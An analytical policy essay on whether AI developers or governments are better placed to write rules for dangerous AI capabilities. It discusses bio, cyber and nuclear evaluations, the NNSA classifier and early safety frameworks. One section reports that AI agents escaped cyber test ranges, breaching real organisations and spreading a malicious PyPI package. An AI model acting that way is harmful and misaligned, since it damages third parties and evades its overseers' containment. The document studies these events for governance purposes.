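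SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied tests that don't need human participants for each new model. It designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virology laboratories, and compared the models' answers with those of scientists working within their own specialities. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year. Such a test is quick to repeat, but the laboratory trial suggests that a high score may not translate into practical help for a novice.

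SecureBio also tested models directly before release. OpenAI gave it two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and switched off the filter on biological content. SecureBio found that the model scored higher than every human expert on its fixed questions, but the results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out step by step. Training may still have led GPT-5.5 to refuse some requests with the filter off, so OpenAI gave SecureBio less access than it would have by providing a model without safeguards.

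Government testers gradually joined the contractors. One of Anthropic's later system cards includes a virology uplift trial, expert red teaming, and red teaming with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Another includes all of these and a creative biology trial. By then government testers were working on the same questions as the hired specialists, though under voluntary agreements with the developer.

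### Cyber ranges and escaped tests

Early cybersecurity tests often used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds and exploits a weakness in a piece of software. Tests on a range are closer to a real attack. A range is an isolated computer network that resembles an organisation's own, with weaknesses for an attacker to find. A model has to explore the network, break into one machine and use it to reach others until it achieves the testers' goal, such as copying a set of files.

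Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Claude on simulated networks of about 50 machines. In early 2025, Claude could not succeed in them on its own. With software tools built by cybersecurity researchers, the same model followed simple instructions and reproduced an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. A developer that tested Claude without the tools would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

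Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models on a set of tasks called FrontierCyber. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model averaged 100% in simulated attacks on networks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for finding and exploiting software weaknesses rose from 85% to 100%, while the average for evasion tasks barely changed, at 52%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

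Once a model scores 100% on a test, the test cannot measure further progress, and the developer needs someone to build a harder one. The developer could turn to Irregular, but academics can also build cyber ranges, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has its own.

A cyber test range is safe only while it is isolated from real systems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had made a malicious package for PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Less than three weeks before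 the disclosure, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's response illustrates the risk of depending on a few outside suppliers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During such a halt, outside measurements are unavailable to the developer and to any official who relies on them. If several developers use ranges from the same supplier, one design mistake could also affect all of their tests. The three breaches don't prove that this happened, because a developer can misconfigure a correctly designed range.

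OpenAI promised in 2026 to recommend security controls to outside testing partners for their riskier evaluations. That is sensible, but it means the company under test helps set the conditions for its testers. A public tester could write its own controls but would still have to contain the model, so the breaches are poor evidence that governments would have run safer tests. They do show that having the models and the money to hire specialists was not enough to run such tests safely.

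### Joining subject knowledge to model knowledge

Defenders of the expertise explanation can argue that perhaps hardly anyone could combine knowledge of weapons with knowledge of language models, even though specialists in each were available for hire. On this view, the developers had an advantage because weapons specialists could learn about the models only by working with the people who had built them. This is a better argument than claiming that the developers knew more biology.

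There is some evidence that the developers had expertise that others lacked. Anthropic wrote that subject experts and model experts had to spend more than 100 hours working closely with a model to understand its true capabilities in a field. Casagrande thought that RAND's teams may have got less out of the models because many researchers were unfamiliar with them. Mouton and colleagues wrote that much of the specialised knowledge needed to assess threats from AI was held by the companies, and that governments had limited capacity to understand the models.

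However, the specialists acquired this combination of skills quickly. The 150 hours Anthropic reported come to less than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Gryphon's staff learned on the job, and within a year they had worked with several developers and with RAND. By then Gryphon had the combined skills as much as Anthropic did, and a government agency could have hired the firm for them.

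*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that did not depend on a developer's permission. Researchers at two outside firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, wrote 1,010 questions and requests about bacterial threats and put them to an openly available model that generally performed about as well as leading commercial ones. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations then rated the answers. The method cannot show what an unreleased model can do, but the study shows that people outside the developers could design the questions, get answers from a model and judge whether those answers were dangerous.

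A shortage of people with both skills is thus a reasonable explanation for the lack of government testing in early 2023, but it becomes less convincing with each later year. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and brought together people from virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that governments knew more about the plans and intentions of attackers, and proposed combining that knowledge with the industry's understanding of AI. If each side lacked something the other had, the shortage was as much a reason for joint rules as for rules written by the developers.

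Even teams with both kinds of knowledge could not say how much uplift was too much. In their study of GPT-4, Casagrande and his co-authors at OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as cause for more concern, but said they did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Two years later, Hong and colleagues still saw no consensus on what would count as meaningful help to a novice. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty when it had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. The decision was Anthropic's because it owned the model and no American regulator had the power to decide instead.

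## Nuclear weapons knowledge and the classifier built with the US government

An AI developer can hire virologists to find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon. It can't do the same for nuclear weapons, because weapons designers can't legally tell an AI company what it would need to know. So although the developer has the model, only the government knows what an answer would have to contain to be dangerous.

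### Why a company cannot write the whole test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called restricted data, as the encyclopedia entry *Born secret* notes, and the 1954 act kept it. According to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it.

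Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data needs no such decision. The entry *Restricted Data* explains that many people read the phrase "all data" in the definition as making information on atomic energy classified from birth, even if no government agency created it. The rules in *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore apply to people who might generate such information as well as to people with authorised access.

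To test a model fully, a company would need questions about the steps where most weapons builders fail, and correct answers to check the model's against. For the hardest steps, the correct answers are restricted data. A company that worked them out itself might be creating restricted data, and its staff could not lawfully get them from someone with a security clearance. The Department of Energy issues permits for private access to restricted data, but under the rules FindLaw reproduces, these cover data on civil uses of atomic energy. The company could still write questions from published physics, but its staff could not tell whether the model's answers about the secret parts were correct.

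The law on privately generated ideas is less settled than the wording of the Act suggests. In 1979 the government went to court over an article on the hydrogen bomb that the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish. The writer had assembled it from unclassified sources. The entry *Born secret* recounts that the court dismissed the case as moot and so never gave a definitive ruling. A developer that wrote its own test of weapons design would therefore take a legal risk of uncertain size.

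### Red teaming in a Top Secret cloud

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). Anthropic says its formal partnership with the agency began in February 2024. Red teaming began that April.

Anthropic brought Claude to the government's testers, using its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare the model for government use. NNSA staff tested it in a Top Secret environment, where they could ask classified questions without revealing them to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the pilot had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, would also cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and would run until February 2025. Anthropic believed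 this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

Claude 3 Sonnet was already available to the public when the tests began, so to start work NNSA needed a copy in a place where its staff could speak freely, not an unreleased model. The partners began red teaming without waiting for an instruction, about six months before President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

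Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and did not publish the results of NNSA's. To protect secrets, NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. NNSA knew more about the model's nuclear and radiological dangers than Anthropic did, but Anthropic still decided whether to release the model.

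### A list that uncleared staff could use

A government can learn from a secret test that a model is dangerous, but the test doesn't help engineers without clearances build a safeguard. After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

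Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they could not test the classifier on real chats and compare results. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This approach was sensible, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the final score came from prompts that the engineers had already used for refinement. If it did,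 the score would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts.

### What 96% accuracy means

The classifier correctly labelled 96.2% of the synthetic prompts. It raised no false alarms and detected 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% as benign.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed weapons query, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives about 0.73. In a test of exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

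The finding of no false alarms is therefore based on roughly 81 benign prompts. That is too few to estimate reliably how often the classifier would raise false alarms in live traffic, where almost every conversation is benign.

For example, if 10 out of a million conversations with Claude were real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, and the classifier detected 94.8% of them, as it did in the test, it would catch nine or ten. The table shows the results for four assumed false-alarm rates. The last column gives the chance that a classifier with that rate would make no errors on 81 benign prompts.

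| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms in a million conversations | Share of alarms that are genuine | Chance of a perfect score on 81 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 5% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,060 | 44% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 92% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 | 99% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would label 99% of the million conversations correctly, better than its test score, but more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.999%, but would catch nobody. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, testers would need to run about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

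The real false-alarm rate across all of Claude's traffic may well be low, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and are easy to label. Conversations about reactors, history or the news are harder. Anthropic wrote that its test result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. An event like that can produce many false alarms at once, which a synthetic test is unlikely to reveal.

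Anthropic dealt with these cases in a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together, and with the extra context the system correctly identified them as harmless. In the example with a 1% rate, a second step that dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept all the genuine ones would leave about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in 12 would be genuine.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds to it. Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of traffic, so an alarm could lead to a further check. If the company used the classifier to block answers, each false alarm could stop an engineering student from getting help with coursework.

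Anthropic said that the classifier performed well on live traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rates for that traffic. Its main example was that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, because the red teamers weren't trying to test the classifier. However, they weren't weapons builders trying to hide their purpose. Missed attempts are also much harder to count than false alarms, since nobody knows which unflagged conversations were dangerous.

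### Whether chatbots matter to weapons programmes

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot would help a nuclear weapons programme much. The basic principles of the weapons have been public for decades, and the main obstacle is getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large industrial plants and years of work. A state that can build such plants can also employ physicists, and better explanations would not give a small group the material it lacks. On this view, the classifier guards against something that hardly anyone could do.

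Much of this is right, and it makes a lone novice with a chatbot less likely to pose a nuclear danger than a biological one. But a model could also help an existing weapons programme. A state that already had the nuclear material, for instance, could save time on design or manufacture. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic set its higher threshold for such weapons at a model that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources, for example through new designs, faster work or lower technical barriers.

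Training a model only on public text also does not guarantee that it is safe. In the *Progressive* case in 1979, the government tried to stop an article that contained no classified documents, because the writer had put scattered facts together. The case shows that officials did not regard public sources as harmless, though it does not prove that the article would have helped anyone build a bomb. A language model can put facts together in a similar way for anyone who asks.

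NNSA's results could help decide between the two views, but they are secret. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that there was a national security imperative in testing whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks, but this explains why NNSA ran tests, not what it found. The list of indicators does not settle the question, because NNSA could have written it after finding real danger or as a precaution. The classifier's scores do not help either, because they measure whether it recognises a suspicious conversation, not whether Claude's answers would have given the user any uplift.

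### Radiological weapons and other developers

A radiological weapon, such as a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An attacker could make one from a stolen medical or industrial source, without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the sceptics' main point does not apply. NNSA's evaluations also cover radiological risks, but the published scores are for nuclear weapons queries, with no separate figure for radiological ones.

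The law also restricts radiological testing less. The definition of restricted data concerns atomic weapons and special nuclear material, and much of what a tester would ask about ordinary radioactive sources appears to fall outside it. Anthropic still relied on its partners for radiological assessments and focused its own work on biological risks, which it thought could have the largest consequences. Secrecy can't be the only reason Anthropic ran no radiological tests, and its priorities probably mattered too.

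Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the other companies could easily adopt the tool. Adoption was voluntary, and the offer alone doesn't show that any of them used it.

OpenAI has accepted that the government has the advantage in this field. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists expertise in nuclear defence, classified intelligence and secure computing among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate. On that basis, it supports official testing and recommends giving CAISI access to classified computing and to specialists from other agencies. But it proposes that developers remain responsible for release decisions and that CAISI have no power to approve or block them.

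The government has also improved its own facilities. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret restricted data, again with Amazon Web Services. It described this as part of its digital modernisation, so the announcement is not evidence that NNSA tests other developers' models there.

### The break with Anthropic in 2026

PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over nuclear testing. The Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

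The order put NNSA's work in doubt because its staff cannot test Claude without using it. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories were also unsure whether they could keep using Claude. None of this establishes whether the partnership ended.

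Anthropic's later documents don't make clear whether NNSA stopped testing. The table of contents of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists chemical and biological evaluations but has no heading for nuclear or radiological ones, as the card for Opus 4.6 did. The break is one possible reason for the change, but Anthropic had also rewritten its safety framework. An earlier version set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes commitments in the new version that depend on thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic dates that version to 24 February, three days before the order, so the missing heading is weak evidence that NNSA stopped testing.

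The classifier could have kept running even if the partnership had ended. Anthropic already had the list of indicators and ran the classifier on its own traffic, so an order to federal agencies would not have switched it off. But the company could not have replaced the secret testing of new models by itself. It ran no nuclear evaluations of its own in February 2026, so losing NNSA would have left it without any unless it found another partner with the same clearances.

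### Who led the work

NNSA led the assessment of the nuclear threat. Its staff tested the model, decided which signs of weapons development mattered and checked the classifier's labels. Anthropic supplied the model, generated the synthetic prompts and built the classifier. It also decided how much traffic to monitor and how to respond when the classifier flagged something. The partners announced no minimum detection rate, and no binding rule followed for Anthropic or any other developer.

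If whoever knew most about a threat wrote the rules on it, the US government should have written the rule on nuclear weapons first. NNSA needed Anthropic's model and engineering, which is a good explanation for why the two built the classifier together, but not for why the government stopped there. By August 2025 NNSA had a list of indicators that a company could use. Officials could have proposed that every frontier developer screen for them, and they would not have needed to see another unreleased model to do so. But NNSA was responsible for looking after nuclear weapons, and regulating AI companies was not part of its job.

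## The first safety frameworks and who wrote them

AI companies published the safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024, but a nonprofit worked out much of the design. The British government also asked for such policies before most developers had one.

### From the White House to Seoul

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts test whether new models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy themselves. They also agreed to report on these tests, but accepted no capability threshold and did not promise to stop if a test went badly. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than already released models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies intended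 to keep them until regulation on much the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It based the policy's structure on American biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Claude 2 was at AI Safety Level 2, which required little beyond existing practice. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially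 increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

Anthropic cited the red teaming with biosecurity experts and a study of autonomy with ARC, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4. Both sets of tests were on a model similar to Claude 2, and both put it below level 3. Much of the remaining material came from outside the company. Anthropic thanked ARC for "substantial advice and collaboration", based its security measures on a forthcoming RAND report, and said it had followed emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

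In the same month Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the government's AI summit in November. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six that did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. That day the government also published a guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first of its nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", is close to Anthropic's policy. Under it, developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

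The British government wrote its guide without relying on access to unreleased models. The guide's section on scaling cites no test results, and the government thanked ARC, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other outside bodies for their contributions. It also showed the draft to the companies. The guide was more demanding than Anthropic's policy in one respect. It suggested that developers consult outsiders, including governments, when setting thresholds, because the risks fall on society. But the government said that the guide was not policy and did not recommend any particular combination of measures.

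According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI's framework was still in development when the company gave its update for the summit on 26 October. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team for the work and a public contest on catastrophic misuse. The contest offered $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten winners, partly to find less obvious dangers. OpenAI would have had less reason to run it if the company had already known everything relevant about the threats.

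OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The company assigned its preparedness team, led by Aleksander Mądry, to maintain the framework. OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing scaling policies, linked to ARC's account of the idea, and presented the framework as one way to meet its White House commitments.

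OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and gave a rationale for each, but none of the rationales cites a test of a model. For example, a model would score high for weapons if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to create a known threat. OpenAI's reasons were that many more people could then create one, and that the materials for biological and chemical weapons are easier to get than those for other weapons of mass destruction. A biosecurity specialist could have written this threshold and its rationale without having used GPT-4.

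Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels. In a later version, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company explains that it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. This method starts from knowledge of threats, and tests of the model come afterwards.

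Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. OpenAI said the commitments were in line with steps it had already taken. By then, governments were asking the rest of the industry to copy what three developers had done.

### The nonprofit behind the design

ARC's evaluation team, now METR, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic published its policy, but the ideas were older. In its announcement, Anthropic credited the team with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. The team credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder.

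The team wanted a policy to answer five questions:

- Which results would show that it was unsafe to continue?
- Which protections does the developer need before that point?
- How will it test for warning signs?
- Will it pause if it cannot improve its protections in time?
- How can others check that it is keeping its word?

One example concerned a future model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures. The developer would have to stop users from getting such help and stop thieves from copying the model. If it could not stop users from getting that help, it should not use the model even internally. The team cited published work by biologists for the underlying threat.

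ARC's members no longer worked for a developer when they produced a design that developers adopted. A defender of the expertise explanation could argue that they were hardly ordinary outsiders, since Christiano and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI and the team had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. But they needed only some experience with advanced models, not a model of their own, and a government could have hired people with that experience.

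METR's reasons for starting with companies had more to do with speed. It described the policies as a first step that concerned developers could take themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Companies could adopt the policies quickly and gain experience that would help later regulators, who would probably want higher standards. This gave developers a special role, because running the tests and safeguards would teach them things that nobody could learn from a draft. In October 2023, after readers worried that METR's page presented such policies as a good substitute for regulation, the team edited it to reject that reading.

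### One threshold in detail

Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous replication is precise enough to separate measurement from judgement. It listed five example tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours, including planting a hidden trigger in an openly available language model and adding a feature to a web programming library. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

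| Part of the threshold | Anthropic's choice in 2023 | What the choice required |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the tasks | Two to eight hours for a human expert | Software and security expertise, and trials with people |
| Passing a task | One success in ten attempts | Experience of how easily a model improves from a 10% success rate |
| Meeting the threshold | At least half the tasks passed | A judgement about how early the warning should come |
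| Version of the model | Further trained, at up to 1% of the original training cost | The unreleased model and the means to train it |
| Score | Measured for each new model | Access to the unreleased model |

The choice of "half the tasks" strongly affects whether a model meets the threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt at any task. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing a given task at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If there are five tasks, it has about a 77% chance of passing at least three and so meeting the threshold. If Anthropic had required all five, that chance would have been only about 12%. Testers need the model to measure the 10% success rate, but to choose between three tasks and five, they need to judge how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a safe one.

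Anthropic also built in a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without later improvements in technique. It aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and it planned to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model would narrowly avoid the warning at one test, grow fourfold, and trigger the warning at the next test while still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Checking whether a particular set of tests gives a sixfold margin requires data on how abilities grow during training, which only developers had for the newest models. Deciding whether a factor of six is cautious enough requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

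For weapons, Anthropic set no comparable figure. Its threshold was a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged disagreement even about what increase would be meaningful. By then it had the model, the test results and months of work with biosecurity experts. With more access, Anthropic could have measured the increase better, but it would still have had to decide how large an increase to accept.

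The early outside criticism of OpenAI's framework concerned the same kind of choice. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought its "critical" thresholds and its "high" threshold for autonomy were set too high. He didn't need OpenAI's test data to argue this, because OpenAI had based the thresholds on reasoning that anyone could read.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk as a probability. American aviation, by contrast, has a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The three wrote for a series published by MIRI, a research institute whose staff are unusually pessimistic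 about advanced AI, and they think building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Readers who disagree can still check the frameworks for the omissions.

Developers with broadly comparable models also disagreed about which dangers to include. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a persuasion category, but the second version no longer covers it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison. Anthropic recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. If test results had determined the rules, the three companies' choices should have been more similar.

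### The reasons the authors gave

None of the developers justified its framework by claiming that only developers could have written one. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would have to solve safety problems before they could sell more powerful models. It also offered its policy as inspiration to policymakers. OpenAI's main reason was that the study of catastrophic risk had fallen far behind. When Mądry said "We really need to have science" in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), he was describing a gap in everyone's knowledge, including OpenAI's.

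The UK Government gave the clearest support for the expertise explanation. It wrote that developers would be "best placed to determine" which of its suggested processes applied to them, and noted a large gap in information between developers and those who oversee them. Yet it also wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. If that is possible, the developers' advantage is information that they can share. The government also said it was leaving the choice to companies because it favoured innovation and wanted flexible, proportionate measures. Better access to models would not necessarily have changed that political preference.

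The White House called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations and said new laws would be necessary. This fits the view that companies filled a gap until a legislature acted.

It is harder to test whether companies wanted to forestall legislation, because a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it. Collman and colleagues accuse OpenAI of actively opposing enforceable regulation, which would fit that motive. Anthropic's policy, the British request and a California state senator's call for responsible scaling all date from about September 2023, so Anthropic may have been responding to political interest, helping to create it, or both. Several later frameworks followed pledges that governments had organised, and official pressure is the more likely cause for those.

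### How the pledge to pause changed

If developers wrote the rules because they knew the most, we would expect them to have revised the rules mainly when they learned something new. Some revisions fit this pattern. In 2023 Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and planned to update the policy as the company learned more, mostly in small steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, attributed the update to lessons from the first year and kept the commitment not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

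Other changes are harder to attribute to learning. The first policy included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had since removed this promise, though model tests could not have shown that a company can survive a pause without money.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. It had promised in 2023 to define level 4, along with tests for its warning signs, before training a level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy contained broad capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed tests. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its revision of October 2024. It also denied that it could change the policy at any time, because its board had to approve changes after consulting a trust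 that Anthropic had set up to hold the company accountable. Anthropic may have changed its policy partly because of what it had learned, since it had warned from the start that level 4 tests would be difficult to design. But Anthropic itself decided whether it still had to keep the promise.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A summary of the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the company's reasons as practical challenges and lessons from more than two years of using the policy. The new version adds recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

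Experience could well explain the risk reports and the external review. It explains dropping the pledge less well, because tests can show that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but not that the company should continue without adequate ones. The appendix on competitors suggests that competition was part of the reason.

In 2023 Anthropic gave competition little weight. To avoid a race to the bottom, it refused to count other companies' language models when measuring how much its own model added to existing risk. It allowed for loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. OpenAI had already announced in April 2025, before the third version of Anthropic's policy appeared, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI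 may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

A pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do faces a serious objection. If a careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. ARC's team anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception. A developer in this position should first try everything else, including campaigning intensively for regulation. If it then continued, it should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Critics doubted that voluntary promises would hold under competitive pressure. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's reporter in February 2024 that such promises work only until competition takes over as companies approach human-level AI.

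This argument is a reason for governments to write the rule. A legislature can require every developer in its jurisdiction to pause under the same conditions, which no single company can do, although foreign rivals would remain a problem. It would need test results to apply the rule to a particular model, but it could decide that all companies should face the same rule without access to an unreleased model.

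### Companies that published late or thinly

More than a year after ARC and Anthropic introduced the idea, *The current state of RSPs* listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having something like a scaling policy. Several other companies had promised to publish theirs by February 2025. Meta and xAI published frameworks that month, though xAI's was a draft. Meta had sent the British government a general statement of its safety policies in October 2023. It then took about 16 months to publish a framework, although it had capable models and people who could test them throughout that time.

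Meta had a commercial reason to hesitate, because it released its models for anyone to download and modify. Anthropic had written in 2023 that a level 3 model released this way might be unable to pass its safety tests, since users could train the safeguards away. A framework like Anthropic's would therefore have been more costly for Meta, regardless of its staff's expertise.

By December 2025, 20 companies had made the Seoul commitments and 12 had published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 had not. METR checked whether the 12 documents contained nine common elements, but did not assess the quality of those elements. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a developer may underestimate the danger.

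The gaps in the frameworks do not correspond to the developers' technical ability. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that is not among the leading developers, covered all nine elements. xAI trains some of the most capable models, but its framework lacked conditions for halting development, plans to draw out a model's full abilities, and a testing schedule. Cohere's framework covered only four elements and dealt mainly with risks in particular uses, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

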